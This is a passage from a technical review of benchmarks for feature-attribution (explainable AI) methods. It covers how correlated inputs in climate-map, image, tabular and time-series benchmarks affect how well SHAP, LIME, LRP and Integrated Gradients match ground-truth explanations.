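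Deep Taylor decomposition and the LRP-αβ rule did worse for another reason. In the version tested, LRP-αβ passes on only positive terms, so every cell gets the same sign as the prediction. On one map with a positive prediction, it gave the whole Atlantic a positive contribution, although the true contributions there were mainly negative. When Mamalakis and colleagues ignored the signs in the answer key, both methods had a correlation of about 0.58 with it on this map.

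The best methods, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, reached an agreement of only 0.8 with the ground truth. Applied to the target function itself, they would have matched it perfectly, so nearly all of their shortfall must come from differences between the network and that function. The results for linear regression fit this explanation. It was less accurate than the network, and its Input × Gradient attributions agreed with the ground truth only at about 0.55.

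A network with an R² of 99% may therefore still have learned the wrong contribution for some cells. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to synthetic benchmarks in general and trust the benchmarks' answer keys only for hand-built models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports a related finding for a network that emulates the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of chaotic equations. Explanations of that network could be least reliable where its forecasts were best.

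### How equally accurate networks come to differ

Correlation makes it easier for a network to predict well with the wrong contributions. Suppose the target is x1 + x2, where both cells have variance 1 and their correlation is r. A network learns 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 instead, and so gives the first cell three times the weight of the second. Its error is 0.5·(x1 − x2), and it explains a share of

R² = 1 − 0.25·(1 − r)/(1 + r)

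of the variance. This is 75% at r = 0, 92% at r = 0.5 and 99.4% at r = 0.95. The reverse network, 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, is just as accurate. With nearly identical cells, the training data give a network little reason to prefer the true weights to either of these, and its random starting weights may decide the matter.

This is the Rashomon effect again, and here the correlation between inputs determines how far apart the equally good models can be.

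### 360 networks

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025, *Environmental Data Science*) measured the effect of correlation by varying its strength. They used a slightly different grid with 460 ocean cells and made nine sets of correlations, each stronger than the last. At each step, they took a weighted average of the previous correlation matrix and a matrix of ones, which is equivalent to adding the same random warming or cooling to every cell of a map and then rescaling the result.

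If we follow the printed formula step by step, two originally uncorrelated cells have a correlation of 0.10 in the first set, 0.85 in the fifth, 0.94 in the sixth and more than 0.999 in the ninth. Negative correlations weaken before they turn positive, so Krell and colleagues checked that the overall strength of correlation still increased.

For each of the nine strengths, Krell and colleagues generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps. They trained 360 networks, ten on each dataset. The ten differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They then compared each network's attributions on 100 validation maps with the ground truth and with the other networks' attributions. They concentrated on Input × Gradient and SHAP, which gave similar results.

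Average agreement with the truth did not fall as correlation rose, although the researchers had expected it to. With 1,000 maps, it increased at first. But the spread in agreement widened considerably, with a sharp jump at the sixth correlation strength. Some attributions were then closer to the truth than before, while others were much further from it.

Larger datasets raised the average and narrowed the spread. Krell and colleagues describe the agreement with a million maps as near-perfect at every strength, though they still call the alignment imperfect in their conclusion. Their published plots show the distributions but don't list averages. In the original benchmark, the average was about 0.8 with a training set of nearly the same size.

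Krell and colleagues suspect that stronger correlation makes the prediction task easier, and that this kept average agreement from falling. For example, if all cells of a map had nearly the same value, the target would depend on little more than one number, and a network could predict it from very few cells. High accuracy would then be almost no evidence that the network had learned the 460 separate functions. The close agreement with a million maps is therefore surprising for the strongest correlations, since a network could be accurate without it.

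### Did the networks change, or did the methods fail?

The spread may be wider because the networks learned different functions, which the attributions describe correctly, or because the attribution methods work less well on correlated inputs. Krell and colleagues favour the first explanation and support it with two scores that compare an attribution with the network's behaviour.

*Faithfulness correlation* measures how the network's output changes when 50 randomly chosen cells are set to zero. The score is the correlation, over 30 repetitions, between these changes and the summed attributions of the chosen cells. *Monotonicity correlation* compares the size of each cell's attribution with the average change in output when that cell alone is replaced in turn with five typical values.

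Both scores rose slightly at first as the correlation strengthened, then barely changed. Krell and colleagues infer that the attributions remained faithful and that the networks had learned different functions of similar accuracy. A third measure is consistent with this inference, since the attributions were spread over more cells when correlation was strong.

The two scores give only limited support for this, however. Faithfulness correlation has the usual weakness of deletion tests, which is that it evaluates the network on inputs unlike its training data, such as a strongly correlated map with values of about 2 everywhere except for 50 scattered zeros. SHAP also replaces some cells with a baseline before evaluating the network. The natural baseline here is zero, the average anomaly, so SHAP and the faithfulness score perform much the same operation and would tend to agree however strongly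 the cells are correlated.

For a network that adds up one term per cell, faithfulness correlation with enough repetitions equals the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output from setting single cells to zero. The metric then compares the attributions with occlusion, and SHAP with a zero baseline gets a perfect score whether or not the cells are correlated.

Other faithfulness tests might have given different results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depend strongly on the values that replace the deleted features. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that each of three common criteria can reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. The criteria are whether the highlighted features are enough for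 the prediction, whether the prediction suffers without them, and whether the attributions predict the effect of small changes. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness scores can also penalize a correct attribution when several cells act together.

As further evidence, they report that SHAP values for blocks of cells were almost the same as the summed values of the single cells. They argue that the two would differ if correlation had distorted the single-cell values. But for a function that is a sum of separate terms, a block's interventional Shapley value always equals the sum of its cells' values, so the match may reflect the simple form of the target. In an earlier study of FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others had found large differences between the two calculations. The choice of grouping could even reverse the description of what the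 model was doing.

The million-map datasets are better evidence for their explanation. They had the same correlations as the small datasets and were tested with the same attribution methods, yet the attributions matched the truth closely. If correlation itself had made the methods inaccurate, training the network on more data should not have solved the problem. Low network accuracy can't explain the wider spread in the small datasets either, because the networks became more accurate as the correlation grew.

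The explanation is probably right for these methods and for networks that come close to a plain sum. Krell and colleagues also tried LIME but left it out of the analysis because its attributions barely agreed with the ground truth, so the finding does not cover LIME. They consider convolutional networks an important next test. A companion benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), already covers such networks. It uses synthetic images of shapes to test whether attribution methods recover the sign of each pattern's contribution.

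The networks 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 are different functions, but they make almost the same predictions on every realistic map when r = 0.95. Their difference shows only if one cell changes without the other. That matters if a temperature buoy breaks, but a climate scientist who reads either attribution as a statement about the ocean will be misled.

### Comparing retrained networks

A scientist with real data doesn't know the true attributions, but can train the same network several times. Krell and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship in which the more the ten networks' attributions for a map agreed with one another, the closer they were to the true attributions. They suggest using disagreement between retrained networks as a warning that correlated features are affecting the attributions.

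Agreement between the networks is less informative than disagreement, because they can share a bias. Suppose the target equals x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.95 with x1. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, spreads the weight over both inputs. If the penalty added to the mean squared error is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.64 for x1 and 0.31 for x2. The model explains almost 99% of the variance, and retraining it gives the same wrong weights every time.

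Changing only the starting weights also explores a limited range of models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares three sources of randomness in training. Different starting weights often produced a wider range of accuracies, and so fewer networks close to the best. Shuffling the training data and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) generally produced more of these networks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that the type of model matters, so ten copies of one architecture may agree while an equally accurate model of another type disagrees with all of them.

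One can also average the attributions. For a map with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, the two mirror-image networks give the cells contributions of (1.5, 0.45) and (0.5, 1.35). Their average is (1, 0.9), which matches the true contributions for the target x1 + x2.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, make a general argument for averaging. Suppose equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders. Any ranking must then either change when we retrain or contradict some of the models, unless it declares the two features tied. They conclude that no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put all features in order at once.

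Averaging over retrained models makes the ranking stable, but the ranking no longer orders every feature. Caraker and colleagues put the minimum number of models at 2.71·σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference in importance between two features and σ is its standard deviation across retrained models. If σ is three times Δ, this gives 25 models. If the two features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number of models will rank one above the other.

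In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings of features by overall importance in a model, whereas Krell and colleagues compared attributions for individual maps. An average across networks also does not describe any single network, so it is better suited to questions about the ocean than to questions about a particular model in use.

### Scoring groups of neighbouring cells

If networks differ mainly in how they divide attribution between neighbouring cells, summing the attributions over those cells should remove much of the difference. In the example with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, the two networks' attributions for each cell differ widely, but their sums are 1.95 and 1.85, close to the true 1.9.

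Krell and colleagues tested this with SHAP on four of the ten networks per dataset, using square blocks from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 cells. Agreement with the truth was already substantially higher with 2 × 2 blocks than with single cells, and it tended to rise more for the strongly correlated datasets. They conclude that most of the differences between attributions were local.

Part of the improvement would occur even if the networks did not shift credit between neighbouring cells. Neighbouring cells have similar true contributions, so these add up within a block while unrelated errors partly cancel. If four cells have equal true contributions and independent errors, summing them raises a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.94. The larger gains for strongly correlated data are therefore better evidence of shifted credit than the improvement itself.

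Blocks also make the map coarser. A cell in this grid is about 1,100 kilometres from north to south, so a 2 × 2 block spans 2,200 kilometres and an 8 × 8 block nearly 9,000. Square blocks also don't help when attribution shifts between two distant regions that vary together. Cells could be grouped by correlation instead, but Krell and colleagues point out that the choice of correlation threshold would be subjective.

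### An ocean without a background

Every cell in these benchmarks contributes to the target, because the random slopes make it practically impossible for a cell's function to be zero everywhere. The correlations are therefore always between relevant features. The maps have no irrelevant background features, like the wall behind an object in a photograph.

Every cell contributes to the target, so the benchmark tests how well a method divides credit among relevant features and can't measure false-positive attribution. The target is also a noise-free function of the temperatures themselves, so a network has no disturbance to subtract using a suppressor.

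A small change, setting the functions of all Indian Ocean cells to zero, would add a background. Those cells would no longer affect the target but would keep their observed correlations with the Pacific. One could then train networks on 1,000 and on a million maps and measure how much attribution falls on the Indian Ocean in each case.

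## What correlations the benchmarks contain, compared

The climate maps have correlations measured from observations but no irrelevant features. BAM has irrelevant features, but its main dataset keeps them independent of the relevant ones. Clark and colleagues criticise most of a group of six works for lacking irrelevant features that are correlated with relevant ones as they would be in real data. Three of the six are CLEVR-XAI, the relabelled photographs of Zhou and colleagues, and OpenXAI. The other three test attribution methods on drawings of cells, on a larger version of BAM and on ordinary photographs.

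### Drawn cells, more pasted objects and ordinary photographs

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew simple cells in nine classes that differ in features such as a bar across the middle, the colour of the border or the number of tails, and added a tenth class with no cell. The ground truth is 0.9 for features that distinguish the classes, 0.4 for the rest of the cell and 0 for the background. A pixel counts as a hit only if its attribution falls in the matching range.

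The benchmark covers eight methods, including two versions of SHAP, on three networks with accuracies between 95% and 99%. Recall was generally low because the heatmaps tended to mark the cell's edges and leave its inside blank. Such heatmaps may be correct, since a network can recognise a cell without using its whole body. If the distinguishing features cover a fifth of the cell, a heatmap that marks exactly those features has a recall of 0.2. The ground-truth key is also questionable for plain round cells. These differ from barred cells in their empty middle, but the key gives the middle a value of 0.4 and the border, which both kinds of cell have, a value of 0.9.

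The cells appear on three kinds of background, and Tjoa and Guan describe no relationship between a cell and its background. However, they noticed that DeepLIFT produced heatmaps of very different quality for two correctly classified cells of the same class. They suggested that the background may distort the heatmaps but did not test this.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) extended BAM to 53 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, the preprint of the 2021 conference paper that Clark and colleagues cite. They again placed the objects at random, which gave about 2.6 million training images. They also found that BAM's model contrast score favours methods whose attributions are high everywhere. Their replacement score compares the object's share of the total attribution in the object network with its share in the scene network.

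On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score of five methods, 0.49, but the lowest score on the replacement, 0.21. Its ResNet-50 heatmap has only 7 × 7 cells, which puts much of the attribution past the object's edge. On VGG16, where the grid is 14 × 14, Grad-CAM came second with 0.69. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, came first on both networks.

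Li and colleagues also used unaltered photographs, where objects and surroundings are naturally correlated. They looked for images on which the network was confident and the heatmap passed an insertion test but had its highest point outside the labelled object. In several of these, the network seemed to recognise a person by a horse or a motorbike. It also reported a person in a picture that contained only a motorbike, which supports this reading. The person's outline would be the wrong ground truth for scoring such a network's heatmaps.

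In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) applied 14 methods to eight standard image collections and compared deletion tests and similar measures. They did not build a ground-truth dataset, and they excluded BAM because its scores work only on its own dataset.

Their closest equivalent to a ground truth is an adversarial patch, a small image designed to change the network's prediction when pasted onto a photograph. If the patch succeeds, a correct attribution should highlight it. The score is the overlap between the patch and an equal number of top-ranked pixels, divided by the total area they cover. If half of those pixels fall on the patch, the score is one third. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP scored highest, but both return coarse heatmaps, which suit a compact patch.

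### The correlations side by side

The "Correlated?" column below shows whether features that the answer key marks as relevant are correlated with features it marks as irrelevant. A "relative" ground truth compares networks trained on different labels or data. Shared lighting counts as shared noise. "Immaterial" means that a fixed formula or hand-set weights determine the output, so no model can learn to exploit a correlation.

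| Benchmark | Data | Ground truth | Correlated? | Through | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, main set | Objects on photographs | Relative | No | – | – |
| BAM, ten smaller sets | Objects on photographs | Relative | Yes | Outside cause | By hand |
| Extended BAM | Objects on photographs | Relative | No | – | – |
| Drawn cells | Drawings | Data-based | None described | – | – |
| CLEVR-XAI | Rendered solids | Data-based | Possibly | Shared noise | By hand |
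| FunnyBirds | Rendered birds | Model-based | Possibly | Shared noise | By hand |
| "Where's Waldo?" shapes | Shapes on pictures | Data-based | No | – | – |
| Relabelled photographs, r = 0.5 | Altered photographs | Data-based | For some alterations | Shared noise | Real photographs |
| Relabelled photographs, r above 0.5 | Altered photographs | Data-based, as a range | Yes | Outside cause, shared noise | By hand, real photographs |
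| *AttributionLab* | Coloured patches | Model-based | No | – | – |
| *XAI-Units*, hand-built networks | Tables | Model-based | Immaterial | – | – |
| *XAI-Units*, balanced images | Shapes on textures | Data-based | No | – | – |
| Part-removal framework of 2026 | Silhouettes, series, tables | Model-based | None built in | – | – |
| 64-pixel images | Generated images | Data-based | Yes | Shared noise | By hand |
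| *XAI-TRIS*, white noise | Generated images | Data-based | No | – | – |
| *XAI-TRIS*, smoothed noise | Generated images | Data-based | Yes | Shared noise | By hand |
| *XAI-TRIS*, photographs | Shapes on photographs | Data-based | Yes | Shared noise | Real photographs |
| Brain lesions | Altered scans | Data-based | Yes | Shared noise | Real scans |
| Watermarks on pets | Altered photographs | Relative | Yes | Outside cause, shared noise | By hand, real photographs |
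| XAI-Bench, main sets | Tables | Model-based | Yes | Shared signal | By hand |
| XAI-Bench, wine and fires | Tables | Model-based | Irrelevant features unknown | Unknown | Estimated |
| OpenXAI, generated | Tables | Data-based | Barely | Cluster membership | By hand |
| OpenXAI, real | Tables | Model-based | Presumably | Unknown | Real tables |
| Redundant and noise columns | Tables | Data-based | Only the redundant ones | Shared signal | By hand |
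| *AGOP-IxG* | Tables | Data-based | None described | – | – |
| Shifted block | Time series | Data-based | Over time, in some backgrounds | Shared noise | By hand |
| Spike | Time series | Data-based | Over time | Shared noise | By hand |
| State and Switch-Feature | Time series | Data-based | Yes | Shared signal | By hand |
| Fixed formula | Time series | Model-based | Immaterial | – | – |
| TimeX datasets | Time series | Data-based | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
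| GRAIL, synthetic | Time series | Data-based | No | – | – |
| xaitimesynth | Time series | Data-based | Depends on the background | Shared noise | By hand |
| Climate maps | Temperature maps | Data-based | No irrelevant features | – | Estimated |

The rows whose correlations were estimated from real measurements (the climate maps and the imitations of wine and forest fire data) have no features known to be irrelevant. For the benchmarks that have both real correlations and known irrelevant features, researchers altered a real image or inserted something into it. They know how the image changed, but they also chose where to make the change and how it relates to the rest of the scene.

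### Does the criticism fit the six works?

The criticism applies to the extended BAM, whose objects are unrelated to their scenes. It also applies to the drawn cells, as far as the paper describes them.

This objection only partly fits the other three benchmarks. The objects and the floor in CLEVR-XAI share the same lights, and some of the photographs altered by Zhou and colleagues keep their original lighting inside and outside the altered region. Their paper also tests attention scores and rationales, and an objection about image backgrounds doesn't apply directly to those. OpenXAI makes the columns of its generated table independent within clusters, but it also includes real tables. For the real tables, the ground truth is a model's coefficients, so a suppressor with a large coefficient counts as relevant, and an attribution method that credits it cannot be marked wrong for doing so.

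The work of Gevaert and colleagues is a poor example of a ground-truth benchmark that leaves out correlations, because its photographs have all their natural correlations and no ground truth. Clark and colleagues cite the paper in their introduction among studies that use ground-truth data, and in their discussion as an example of evaluation by "potentially circular criteria". The second description is more accurate, because the paper uses deletion tests, which give higher scores to methods that assign importance to suppressors.

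Two of the six works leave out the correlations, three leave out most of them, and one is not a ground-truth benchmark. Clark and colleagues write "most" in the paper but "many" in an information sheet for the journal, and "many" is easier to defend. Their narrower claim, that these works don't focus on suppressors, holds for all six.

The extended BAM and *XAI-TRIS* both use real photographs as backgrounds, chosen without regard to the object. If realism requires objects to appear in their usual surroundings under matching light, none of the image benchmarks in the table is fully realistic. But placing objects in their usual surroundings would make the background predict the class, so the background would no longer be irrelevant.

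Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a design that avoids this difficulty. It assembles mosaics from images of several classes and checks whether the attribution falls on images of the predicted class. Each object can keep its natural background because the whole image counts as relevant. But the score is then the same whether the attribution falls on a cow or on the meadow around it.

### How four common methods rank

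Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP appear in many of the benchmarks, though rarely all together. The table gives their order where the published results allow one:

| Benchmark | What the key measures | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Location of the target object | LRP, Integrated Gradients |
| FunnyBirds | Effect of removing parts, among other properties | Integrated Gradients, LIME |
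| 64-pixel images | Association with the class | SHAP and LRP, LIME |
| *XAI-TRIS* | Location of the shapes | No stable order, but LIME poor throughout |
| *XAI-Units*, interacting features | Contributions | Integrated Gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| XAI-Bench, ρ = 0.5 | Observational Shapley values | SHAP, LIME |
| OpenXAI, home loans | Slopes | LIME, SHAP |
| *AGOP-IxG*, linear | Contributions | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
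| *AGOP-IxG*, interactions | Contributions | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME |
| Part-removal framework, tables | Effect of a very small change | Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME |
| Climate maps | Contributions | Integrated Gradients and LRP about equal, LIME far behind in the later study |

The clearest disagreement is between XAI-Bench and OpenXAI, which rank SHAP and LIME in opposite orders. The difference between their answer keys largely explains this, since LIME estimates slopes and SHAP estimates contributions. But the keys don't fully explain LIME's results. LIME narrowly led on the linear *AGOP-IxG* table, whose key measures contributions, and came last on the 2026 tables, whose key is close to a slope. The model in the 2026 tables is curved, and LIME may have fitted its straight line over a much wider range than the key's steps of 0.01.

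An attribution method's settings can affect its score as much as the ground truth it is compared against. Examples are the choice of baseline for Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI and the all-or-nothing marking of pixels for LIME on FunnyBirds.

Rankings also change when the kind of key and the correlation stay the same. Using BAM, Yang and Kim found Grad-CAM and the gradient about equally good at leaving the pasted object out of a scene network's explanation. Using the extended BAM, which has the same design, Li and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did worse than the gradient on ResNet-50. They also saw rankings change between networks of the same architecture trained with different settings. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, for 60% to 80% of ImageNet images on most measures, but DeepLIFT did better for most images of handwritten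 digits.

Correlation most clearly affects how the common methods compare with activation patterns. In the two-feature example, the gradient and the activation pattern both get perfect scores under either kind of ground truth when the noise is independent. When the noise correlation is 0.8, with the variances used earlier, the better method depends on the kind of ground truth. Under the data-based ground truth, the gradient's relevance mass accuracy falls to 0.50, while the pattern keeps a perfect score. Under the model-based ground truth, the gradient is still correct and the pattern is wrong.

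There is less evidence that correlation changes the order among the four common methods. LIME's loss of faithfulness in XAI-Bench is weak evidence, because the standard of comparison changed with ρ. LIME also did badly on the white noise of *XAI-TRIS*, where correlation can't be the reason. When Krell and colleagues strengthened the correlations in their climate maps, SHAP and Input × Gradient still gave similar results. A fair test would be to train the same architecture at several noise correlations, with signal strength fixed, and score all four methods against both kinds of key.

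### Which networks researchers have tested

Most of the image results come from convolutional networks, ranging from three or four convolutional layers to VGG16 and ResNet-50. Logistic regression and fully connected networks are common for tables and for the simplest images. The results on shifted-block time series also include LSTMs and transformers.

Differences between architectures are hard to interpret because other things often change too. In Tjoa and Guan's study, AlexNet gave the densest heatmaps and ResNet-34 the sparsest. They suspected that depth was the cause, but adding between one and eight convolutional layers to AlexNet produced no clear trend in precision or recall. ResNet-34 also received larger images, 512 pixels wide instead of 224, which may explain part of the difference.

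Vision transformers divide an image into patches and pass information between patches across the whole image. FunnyBirds included a vision transformer in 2023, and XAI-Units included one in 2025. In XAI-Units, the transformer's heatmaps placed less of the attribution on the object than a convolutional network's heatmaps did.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several types of vision transformer. Methods related to Grad-CAM were not very robust on transformers with global attention, where every image patch can use information from every other. Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, gave stable heatmaps but located objects poorly. Faithfulness correlation, which Krell and colleagues also used, hardly distinguished between methods. The abstract lists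 measures of faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computation required, but mentions no images with a constructed ground truth.

The studies of the 64-pixel images, *XAI-TRIS*, the brain lesions and the pet watermarks did not include vision transformers, so they leave open how much these networks rely on suppressors. A transformer with global attention can compare distant patches in its first layer, so it could use a wall at the far side of a photograph to judge the light on an object. A small convolutional network has to pass that information through several layers. If transformers rely more on distant suppressors, a lower share of attribution on the object would accurately describe the model but count as an error under a data-based key. A simple first test would be to train a vision transformer on the XOR images of *XAI-TRIS*, with white and with smoothed noise, since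 both versions have the same signal weight.
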